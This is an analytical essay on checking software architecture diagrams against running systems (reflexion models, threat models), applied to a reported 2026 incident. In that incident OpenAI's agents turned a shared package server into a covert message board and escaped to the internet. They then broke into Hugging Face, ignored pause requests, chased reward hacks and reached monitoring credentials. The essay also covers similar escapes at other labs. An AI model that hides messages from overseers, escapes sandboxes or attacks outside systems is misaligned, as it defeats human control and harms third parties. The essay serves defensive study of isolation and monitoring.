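In the matching game, pairing different models lowered agreement from 72% to 52%. This suggests that identical weights account for some of the agreement. Common training may also contribute, since different companies' models learn from much of the same text. When copies make the same choice without contact, common training is the likely cause, but a flooded queue is a problem for the operator either way.

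Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the naming experiment's results looked no different from what data leakage would produce, meaning that the models might already have known about such games from their training data. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that leakage is an important problem for this kind of research but doesn't explain their main findings. If the critics are right, the experiment is weaker evidence of how models would behave in an unfamiliar situation, although the groups did still settle on conventions.

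### Testing the group

Running the agents together can reveal effects that would be very hard to see in a diagram, such as the effect of the instruction to check the workspace again. A developer could adapt the private-store comparison to agents A and B by running them once with a shared package server and once with separate ones, then comparing their work.

The size of the test group matters. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 completed a much smaller share of their proposed code changes as groups grew from 10 to 80. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) describes experiments with up to 256 agents, so larger tests are feasible. But nobody can examine every possible combination of agents, since even ten agents form 1,013 groups of two or more, of which only 45 are pairs.

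A small test can also be falsely reassuring. Eichhorn and colleagues removed the message board and gave their five agents a shared folder that the prompt didn't mention. When the folder contained a note from a fictitious agent asking for data, Astra and several other models replied by writing files. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. Yet a few months earlier, without a note from a researcher, OpenAI's agents had turned a package server into a message board that about 1,200 of them used.

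Group size could account for part of that difference. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of leaving the first message, independently of the others. A first message would then appear in about 0.5% of runs with five agents and about 70% of runs with 1,200. The real agents weren't independent and had different tasks, so these figures are only illustrative. But after one agent leaves a message, the others are in the situation that prompted Astra to reply.

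## When the diagram no longer matches the running system

Once agents start leaving messages on a package server, the diagram of their system is out of date, even if it was accurate when drawn. Ordinary software has the same problem because programmers keep changing the code and seldom update the diagram. *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1997) describes design documents and code drifting apart over time. Researchers have studied this drift since the 1990s and built tools to detect it.

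### Lines without a fixed meaning

People can check a diagram against a running system only if each line has a definite meaning. Shaw (1994), in *Procedure Calls Are the Assembly Language of Software Interconnection*, describes a program that processes data in three steps, the second of which also communicates with a satellite, a database and a person's workstation. The diagram uses the same plain line for all of these connections, although one has to keep up with live signals and another carries database operations. Shaw wanted designers to specify each connection separately, including the roles of the parts it joins and the order of events.

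A line from agent A to the package server is just as vague. It doesn't show whether A can create files there, so an engineer who checked only that the two were connected would approve it either way.

Garlan, in *Software Architecture*, recalls that engineers rarely updated informal diagrams after building a system and had "virtually no way" to check the system against them. Garlan also distinguishes drawings of how the code is organized from drawings of what exists when it runs. If a developer runs the same harness code for AI agents a thousand times, the first kind of drawing would show one harness and the second would show a thousand agents.

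### Assumptions inside reused parts

Most systems contain parts that somebody else designed for another purpose. In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) describe building a program called Aesop from four existing pieces of software, all of which had worked well in other projects. The team expected the job to take six months and one person-year of work, but it took two years and nearly five person-years. They blamed almost all of the trouble on undocumented assumptions about the rest of the system that were built into the parts.

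The database, for example, was designed for tools that never interact directly. If two tools worked on the same data at once, it treated this as a conflict and blocked one of them. Aesop's tools were supposed to hand work to one another, so they could block each other permanently. The team had to write its own software to manage access to the database.

This is one team's account of one project, so it doesn't show how common such assumptions are. But a package server could easily bring the opposite assumption into an AI system. Programmers often use these servers to share their own packages with colleagues, and a server designed for this would naturally let users upload files. That feature breaks the design if the users are two agents that a developer wants to keep apart. Garlan and colleagues recommend documenting each part's assumptions about its neighbours and the software beneath it,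 which would at least give an analyst a chance to notice the conflict.

### Linux: 19 expected arrows and 37 real ones

*Linux as a Case Study* (Bowman and Holt, 1999) compared a drawing of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with the kernel's code. The kernel had about 800,000 lines of code and no overall diagram, so the researchers used documents about its individual parts and about similar operating systems to draw the structure they expected. Their drawing had seven subsystems, such as the file system and the memory manager, and 19 of the 42 possible arrows between them.

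They then used software to extract the connections between the kernel's 1,682 source files and assigned each file to a subsystem by hand. The resulting diagram had 37 arrows. The first drawing had no arrow in 23 places, and at least 18 of those places should have had one.

The extra arrows had several causes:

- The drawing showed only users' programs using one subsystem's tools for coordinating work, but the rest of the kernel used them too.
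- The researchers expected file systems that store data on other computers to call the networking code. In two cases, the networking code called the file system.
- Developers bypassed existing interfaces to make the kernel faster.
- Some shortcuts just seemed convenient. One programmer left a comment in the code that ended, "I don't want to create yet another include file."

The 19 arrows came from the researchers' own reading of the documents, not from a diagram that Linux developers used, so some of the mismatch may reflect what the researchers failed to find. A single call is also enough to create an arrow, so the 37 include some minor connections. Bowman and Holt advise against adding them all to the drawing because that would make it harder to understand. Their advice suits a programmer learning how the kernel works, but not an analyst claiming that two parts are separate.

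### Undeclared consumers

Machine learning added more ways for a diagram to mislead. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) describes several, drawn from experience at Google. One is entanglement. A model combines its inputs, so changing one can change how the model uses all the others. Another is the undeclared consumer, a program that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. If the owners change the model, they may break that program.

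AI agents can create new forms of both problems. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. During training, it found rare cases in which agents used improvised channels when the tool was turned off. It believes the agents had generalized from their training with the tool, which would mean that training on one connection affected their behavior where that connection didn't exist.

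OpenAI also found that some agents had written notes on shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test a system. Other agents found the notes and sometimes inferred that they could use the same service to collaborate. These agents were undeclared consumers of the first group's output. In the systems that Sculley and colleagues described, an engineer had normally connected the undeclared consumer, so the owners could find out about it by asking around. When an agent makes the connection during its work, there may be no engineer to ask.

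### Comparing a drawing with the code

Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, considered engineers' drawings "almost always inaccurate" but still useful. A diagram generated entirely from code is accurate, but it may not match the way engineers think about the system. Their method, the reflexion model, keeps the engineer's drawing and marks where it disagrees with the code:

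1. The engineer draws the boxes and arrows that they expect.
2. A tool extracts the actual connections, such as which function calls which.
3. The engineer writes a map that assigns functions or files to boxes.
4. Software uses the map to turn the actual connections into arrows between boxes, then compares them with the drawing.

If H is the set of arrows in the drawing and M is the set of arrows that the software derives from the code, the results fall into three groups:

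- convergences = H ∩ M (arrows in both)
- divergences = M \ H (arrows in the code but not in the drawing)
- absences = H \ M (arrows in the drawing but not in the code)

The engineer looks at the code behind any surprising result, corrects the drawing or the map, and runs the comparison again.

In one trial, a developer who knew similar systems used the method on NetBSD, an operating system with about 250,000 lines of code. The tool had extracted more than 15,000 calls between functions, but the developer's map needed only seven lines because each line could cover many files. The developer had expected the pager, which moves data between memory and disk, to call the file system. Instead, the file system called the pager. The developer concluded that the file system was using information from the pager to run more efficiently. The work took about an hour, not counting the extraction.

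Checking a diagram against the code takes more work for larger programs. A Microsoft engineer spent four weeks comparing a diagram of the spreadsheet program Excel with its code, and the map between the two grew to almost 1,000 entries. Some diagrams do match the code, though. A company that checked a 6,000-line program against its original design found no disagreements.

### A made-up access log

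The same comparison works on a running system. The University of British Columbia's *Reflexion Models*, a web page about the tool, notes that the connections can come from there instead of from source code. Suppose the company with agents A and B has this log:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | container-17 downloads a package from pkg-1 |
| 09:05 | container-23 downloads a package from pkg-1 |
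| 09:11 | container-17 creates the file note.txt on pkg-1 |
| 09:14 | container-23 downloads note.txt from pkg-1 |
| 09:31 | container-17 submits its work to review-1 |
| 09:33 | review-1 downloads a package from pkg-1 |

In the drawing, each agent has arrows to and from the package server and one to the reviewer. The map assigns container-17 to A, container-23 to B, pkg-1 to the package server and review-1 to the reviewer. A download counts as two arrows, one for the request and one for the file that comes back. Creating a file or submitting work counts as one. The comparison gives:

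| Result | Arrows, with the number of log entries behind each |
|---|---|
| Convergences | A to package server (2), package server to A (1), B to package server (2), package server to B (2), A to reviewer (1) |
| Divergences | Reviewer to package server (1), package server to reviewer (1) |
| Absences | B to reviewer (0) |

The divergences contradict two of the drawing's claims. The reviewer gets packages from a server where A can create files, so A might be able to influence a verdict. B's work may be missing from the log because B hasn't finished it, which would be harmless. But the work could also have gone to the engineer without a review, or the log may be incomplete.

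The most important event is a message that A passed to B by leaving a note on the server, which B downloaded. The comparison classes it as a convergence, or expected behaviour, because the drawing already had arrows from A to the server and from the server to B. An analyst would find the message only by reading the entries behind those arrows.

One remedy is to split the arrow from A to the server into two kinds, one for downloading packages and one for creating files, and to draw only the first. The 09:11 entry then becomes a divergence. Another remedy is to add a rule that draws an arrow from A to B whenever B reads something that A wrote. Murphy and colleagues were already adding support for different kinds of arrow in 1995, and they let the engineer choose which kinds to compare.

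The map also depends on knowing which agent did what. If a package server's log records only logins, and the agents share a login, as OpenAI's did, the analyst can't tell whether an entry came from A or B. Giving each agent its own login would make the notes they leave much easier to trace, though it wouldn't stop them from leaving notes.

### Checking threat models at Microsoft

In *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* (2006), Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr used reflexion models to check security diagrams at Microsoft, where one large project had more than 1,400 data flow diagrams. They noted that such a diagram often shows how its author thinks the system works, and that developers sometimes drew one during the security review.

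Even the diagram for Minesweeper, the simple game that came with Windows, was missing two places where data could enter. These were the Registry, a database of Windows settings, and the Game Explorer, which enforces parental controls.

The second test was on part of a large operating system that Microsoft was still developing. The first few comparisons produced about 11 convergences, 44 divergences and 30 absences. The researchers had written the map without help from the developers, and the developer who drew the diagram had split one process into three. After an hour's meeting and a few emails, the team could explain all the disagreements. They made small changes to the diagram and the map, and recorded the harmless differences as exceptions. A high number of divergences may therefore be due more to a bad map than to a dangerous system.

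The third test used internet address lookup software that had already had a security flaw. Its threat model referred to program files that no longer existed. The researchers generated a rough new diagram in a few minutes and found an arrow they didn't expect. They traced the arrow to a function whose documentation discouraged its use because of security weaknesses, and the developers agreed to act.

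These are only three examples, and the researchers don't report how many real omissions the tool missed. The first two comparisons revealed incomplete documentation, and only the third a likely security problem. But reviewers could use the method to see where in the code to look, which helps considerably when a program is too large to read in full.

### What extraction leaves out

To reduce false alarms, Abi-Antoun and colleagues gave their tool some rules that would be risky for a system of agents:

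| Rule | Problem for a system of agents |
|---|---|
| If the tool can't determine an arrow's direction, it accepts the arrow as a convergence and marks it as ambiguous. | The analyst may need to know whether an agent is receiving files or sending them. |
| The tool excludes arrows from a box to itself. | If one box stands for all the agents, every message between agents is an arrow of this kind. |
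| The tool copies trust boundaries from the drawing, because it can't infer them. | The comparison can't show whether the boundary around a sandbox is real. |

The researchers added these rules because the original method produced too many false alarms to be practical. The second rule would matter for the control structure Carlucci and colleagues drew of an AI company, because it shows the coding agent as a single box. A tool that followed this rule could process a complete log of the agents' conversations without reporting anything.

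Extraction also misses connections that depend on what a program does with its input. In Microsoft's operating system, one part saved its settings by starting a second program, which wrote them to the Registry. The tool detected the start but not the instructions passed to the second program, so it reported arrows as absent even though the settings reached the Registry. It also had no information about data that parts shared through global variables, which any part of a program can read or change.

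Agents make this limitation much more serious. A harness may contain a few lines of code that run any command the model writes. Those lines are the same whether the agent sorts a list or attacks a server, so extracting connections from them would show only that the agent can run commands. The diagrams that helped students in the study by Schneider and colleagues came from applications whose programmers had written the connections into the code, whereas an agent can choose its connections while it runs.

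Logs cover some of what code leaves out, but they contain only past events that somebody chose to record. The shared resource matrix can identify a path before anyone uses it, if the analyst has listed the resource. None of these methods reliably reveals a path that depends on an unknown flaw or an unforeseen use of a permitted feature.

On 5 and 6 July 2026, OpenAI restricted which kinds of request agents could make to its package server. On 8 July, agents found a simple new way to pass notes, which was to put the text in folder names. A perfect record of what agents had done up to 7 July would not have shown that method.

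### Testing isolation by trying to break it

An alternative is to attack the system before its agents do. After the incident, OpenAI said it was developing tools that use its own models to regularly test the security of its research environments. The tests are meant to cover supporting services and configuration as well as individual programs. People still take part in the first assessments through the company's existing processes. OpenAI is working towards "continuous agentic red teaming", in which AI agents keep looking for ways through the defences. It is also adding automated probers, which regularly check whether the controls work, and tripwires, which use deception to detect intruders.

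Probers and attacking agents are useful for different problems. A prober can repeat a fixed test, such as trying to contact an outside address from a sandbox every hour. It would soon detect that someone had loosened a network rule, so it is good at catching drift. It won't come up with hiding messages in folder names. An attacking agent might, but its failure to find a path is weaker evidence that none exists if the contained agents are more capable than it is. A tester built from the same model as those agents may think of the same tricks, but it may also share their blind spots.

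These tests also carry some risk, because an agent told to escape may succeed. A developer would need to contain the agent with controls that don't depend on the ones being tested. OpenAI's plan includes two layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster of computers. That should help as long as the same flaw doesn't defeat both.

The old diagram can still be useful because testers can check each gap in it. To test the gap from A to B, one tester would try to make a lasting change from A's sandbox, such as creating a file or folder, while a second tester looked for it from B's sandbox. They should repeat the test whenever the model, the package server or the network rules change.

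Testing every gap separately becomes impractical in a large system, since 1,000 agents have 999,000 possible arrows between them. If the sandboxes are configured identically, testers placed in two of them can instead try every service the two share. This requires a complete list of shared services, and whoever compiles it could use the extracted connections and logs to find services missing from the drawing.

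## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident compared with the intended design

A list of the services that OpenAI's sandboxes shared in spring 2026 would have included Artifactory, OpenAI's package server. The agents used it as a message board, exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

### One container per run, one server for many runs

OpenAI intended each run to have its own container and to get its packages through Artifactory. In most cases the agents were supposed to work alone, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them as "meant to remain isolated from one another".

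Artifactory couldn't enforce that isolation, partly because many runs shared a login by design. OpenAI gave access to its records to investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, and they learned that Artifactory also doesn't keep its users' activity separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents could notice one another installing packages before any of them tried to communicate.

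The shared login was only part of the problem. OpenAI removed it from new runs in early July, but agents had a new message board within days. They needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and they found at least three other ways to leave messages on the same server. Some route between the runs was likely to remain as long as they shared a server that wasn't designed to keep them apart.

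### From a missing file to a message board

On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task with links to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it couldn't open them. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. This didn't work, but the attempt left a file on the server.

Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May, other agents had found notes like this one and were writing their own.

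OpenAI's staff noticed parts of what followed:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly with information from the notes | At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory during an ExploitGym evaluation | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to the evaluation and its message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. |
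| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July | Responders discovered the administrator access, blocked the flaw, removed the shared login from new runs and rebuilt the server. |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and started a new message board later that day | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. |
| 10–13 July | Found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online, then broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't know about the attack. |
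| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day. |

Rebuilding the server wiped the first message board, but OpenAI calls this a side effect. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or appreciate what it meant.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents without naming an owner. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data.

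### How 1,200 agents divided the work

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the main July board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

The board began when an agent that had decided its task was impossible used a folder's name to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the new agent became a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, and some of the agents that accepted them delegated parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

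Agents took on different jobs, such as looking for login details, developing attacks and recruiting volunteers for risky experiments. They adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. This worked in some cases, but in others agents overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to pause, and one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a plan.

The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks as intended. They believed the automated scorer would check their method, so they wanted to learn how it worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 in helping other agents. OpenAI's scorer didn't check the method, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

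Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in. Activity fell sharply early on 12 July, when many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment for reasons the investigators don't know.

The investigators' figures are probably right in outline, but the details need some caution. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model, so a diagram of the investigation would have the shared-weights problem too. The investigators caught Sol making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the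 agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

### An open channel, copied weights and unplanned teamwork

The package server let hundreds of agents use what one agent discovered. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins and posted them on the new board. The next morning it found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face, and after another agent posted a working version, hundreds of agents joined the attack. But the agents had regained internet access on 8 July, about 16 hours before the first sign of the board, so the channel between them explains the scale of the attack better than it explains the escape.

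Shared weights probably made cooperation easier. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of the internal research model. Agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense on their own, which Wijk and colleagues suggest may be because similar models were working on similar tasks. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. OpenAI hasn't published how many agents of each model it launched, so the 95% figure doesn't show that the research model was more inclined than other models to join the attack.

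A habit may also have passed from the first board to the second through the model's weights. OpenAI remarks that it trained the agents behind the July board while the earlier board and its unintended internet access existed. Willison (2026), summarizing a talk by OpenAI in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of this model's training to 11 June and notes that the model could benefit from messages left by earlier models. Rebuilding the server deleted those messages but couldn't reverse any changes training had made to the weights.

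This explanation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't prove it. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during training. It didn't publish a comparison with a similar model trained without access to a board. Agents had also come up with the idea in May, when OpenAI knows of no earlier board they could have learned from.

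The teamwork was partly by design, since OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool. But OpenAI didn't plan for agents with separate tasks to appoint coordinators, recruit volunteers or negotiate over shared equipment. Some agents risked ruining their own task by running experiments to get information that only the others could use. A developer testing one agent at a time couldn't see this, because the agent would have nobody to help. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably couldn't have reached alone.

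### What three diagrams would probably have shown: the author's analysis

OpenAI has published no diagram of this environment from before the incident. The following comparison is a reconstruction from the company's later descriptions, made with knowledge of the outcome:

| Description of the system | What it would probably have shown | What it would probably have left out |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow diagram | Packages passing from the internet to Artifactory and then to a sandbox | Many agents using the same server, and what they could leave there for one another |
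| Control structure | Who runs an evaluation, who can stop it and which alerts they receive | Agents influencing other agents |
| System card | Tests in an isolated environment with some safeguards turned off | The shared login, and what else agents could do with the package server |

A data flow diagram would have been most useful for examining the route to the internet. Artifactory had to cross the boundary around the research network to fetch packages, so an analyst using STRIDE would probably have asked whether an agent could misuse that connection. The analyst might also have asked whether one agent could tamper with what another received. This was a realistic danger, because in July an agent chose a file and got Artifactory to store it under a trusted name, although OpenAI found no evidence that another run downloaded it.

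The analyst would have been much less likely to ask about messages between agents if a single box had stood for every sandbox. OpenAI's list of the risks its controls addressed gives this guess some support. It includes uncontrolled outside connections, forbidden destinations and difficulty tracing a model's network activity, but not communication between agents. OpenAI wrote the list after the incident and may have left things out, but it is the best public evidence of what worried the designers.

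A control structure would have been better suited to the events of 27 June. STPA is designed to identify unsafe control actions, such as failing to stop a dangerous run. The analyst would have had to establish who could stop an ExploitGym run and what they needed to know. In the public documents they studied, Carlucci and colleagues had found no named person or team responsible for pausing a model. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules weren't clear enough.

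Drawing the feedback could also have exposed that OpenAI wasn't using AI monitors to check the models' written reasoning in these evaluations, as it did for many of its other models. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the incident.

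OpenAI's first public statement suggests what a system card might have included. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" in which agents could use the network only to install packages through an internal server. A careful reader could have worked out that this server was a possible route to the internet, but the statement gave no hint that agents in separate runs shared the server and could reach one another through it. The statement was preliminary, so a finished card might not have had the same omission.

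None of the three would normally have shown the possible connection through training. An accurate drawing of the environment on 7 July would have included a new server with no old messages. To show how the first board might still matter, the analyst would have needed to add the deleted server, the June training run and the weights it produced.

### Would a better diagram have prevented it?

By 27 June, some people at OpenAI knew that agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory, so adding the missing arrow to their diagrams wouldn't have told them anything new. The larger problem was that the information didn't lead to action, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* presents the incident largely as a series of missed warnings. A better diagram would have helped only if it had reached the people deciding whether to stop or restart the evaluations.

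The July repairs make the diagram explanation somewhat more plausible. OpenAI concentrated on the administrator access, the login and the requests that agents could make, then gave the new runs another shared server. This would make sense if the responders pictured the danger between the sandboxes and the rest of the network, and thought little about danger between one sandbox and another. But it would also make sense if they were working quickly with incomplete information.

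Unknown software flaws are a stronger explanation for the escape. The agents needed them to reach the internet, and no diagram can list flaws that nobody has discovered. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. Willison (2026) points out that the notes for one Artifactory update credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws, though the company may have found some of them in its review after the incident. A diagram could still have shown how much depended on Artifactory, since a flaw in that one program could give agents a way out. Flaws don't explain the message boards, which the agents built with permissions they already had.

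OpenAI also blames impossible tasks and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and those that spent longer reasoning were more likely to join the board. In training, they had sometimes received rewards after breaking into parts of their environment that they weren't meant to use.

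This explains why agents searched for a way around their restrictions, but not why they could find one another. Removing the impossible tasks from ExploitGym would probably have made the July attack less likely, but it wouldn't have prevented the first board, which began with a file missing from a different task. OpenAI acknowledges that it's difficult to make every task solvable when training models at such a large scale.

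There isn't enough evidence to say that a diagram misled anyone at OpenAI. Outsiders also can't see the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, because its report omits it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). If a better diagram could have made a difference, the best opportunity was probably on 5 and 6 July. OpenAI was already rebuilding the server, and a drawing with two sandboxes instead of one might have prompted someone to ask whether each run should have its own.

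### Unintended internet access at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. The models compromised real systems at three organizations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet.

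According to Defense One (2026), the prompts had told the models they had no real internet access. This gave the models a reason to treat any system they could reach as part of the exercise, so the mistaken description of the environment may have directly affected their behaviour.

Meta had a similar problem when a model being tested exploited a flaw in another company's service. Meta said that Irregular had misconfigured the test and accidentally connected the model to the internet (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google also had three cases in which a model got into real companies' systems during tests, but the model stopped each time it realized this (Willison, 2026).

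The Anthropic and Meta cases fit the diagram explanation better than OpenAI's does. Their intended designs had no internet connection, but the running systems did, and the models could use it without breaking through a barrier. An automated prober like those OpenAI is adding could have revealed the mistake before the tests began.

### OpenAI's case for independent controls

OpenAI concludes that no single control is fully reliable. It wants several independent controls for each security aim, covering prevention, detection and mitigation, so that agents would have to defeat them all. It also warns that agents can combine small weaknesses into an attack that analysts might miss if they assess each weakness separately.

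Counting the controls on a diagram isn't enough to show that a system meets this standard. On 9 July, OpenAI's network rules blocked an agent that tried to contact the internet directly. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which the rules allowed it to use. Each route had a control, but an agent had to defeat only one control to get out.

Suppose two controls each have an independent 10% chance of failing. If both guard the same route, that route is open only when both fail, which happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If each guards a different route, at least one route is open 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). An analyst therefore has to trace every route to the internet and count the controls on each one.

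After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research containers and required virtual machines, which separate an agent's code more strongly from the computer running it. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk agents can reach. These changes should help more than another control on the direct route, because they address the path the agents used.

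Controls can also depend on each other in ways that are hard to see. On 19 July, agents reached a store of 956 passwords and other secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The tool had raised its alert more than two hours earlier, and OpenAI doesn't report that the agents interfered with it. But if they had reached the store before the alert, they might have been able to disable the tool. An analyst who drew the monitoring tool outside the sandbox but left out the store that held its credentials could have missed this danger.
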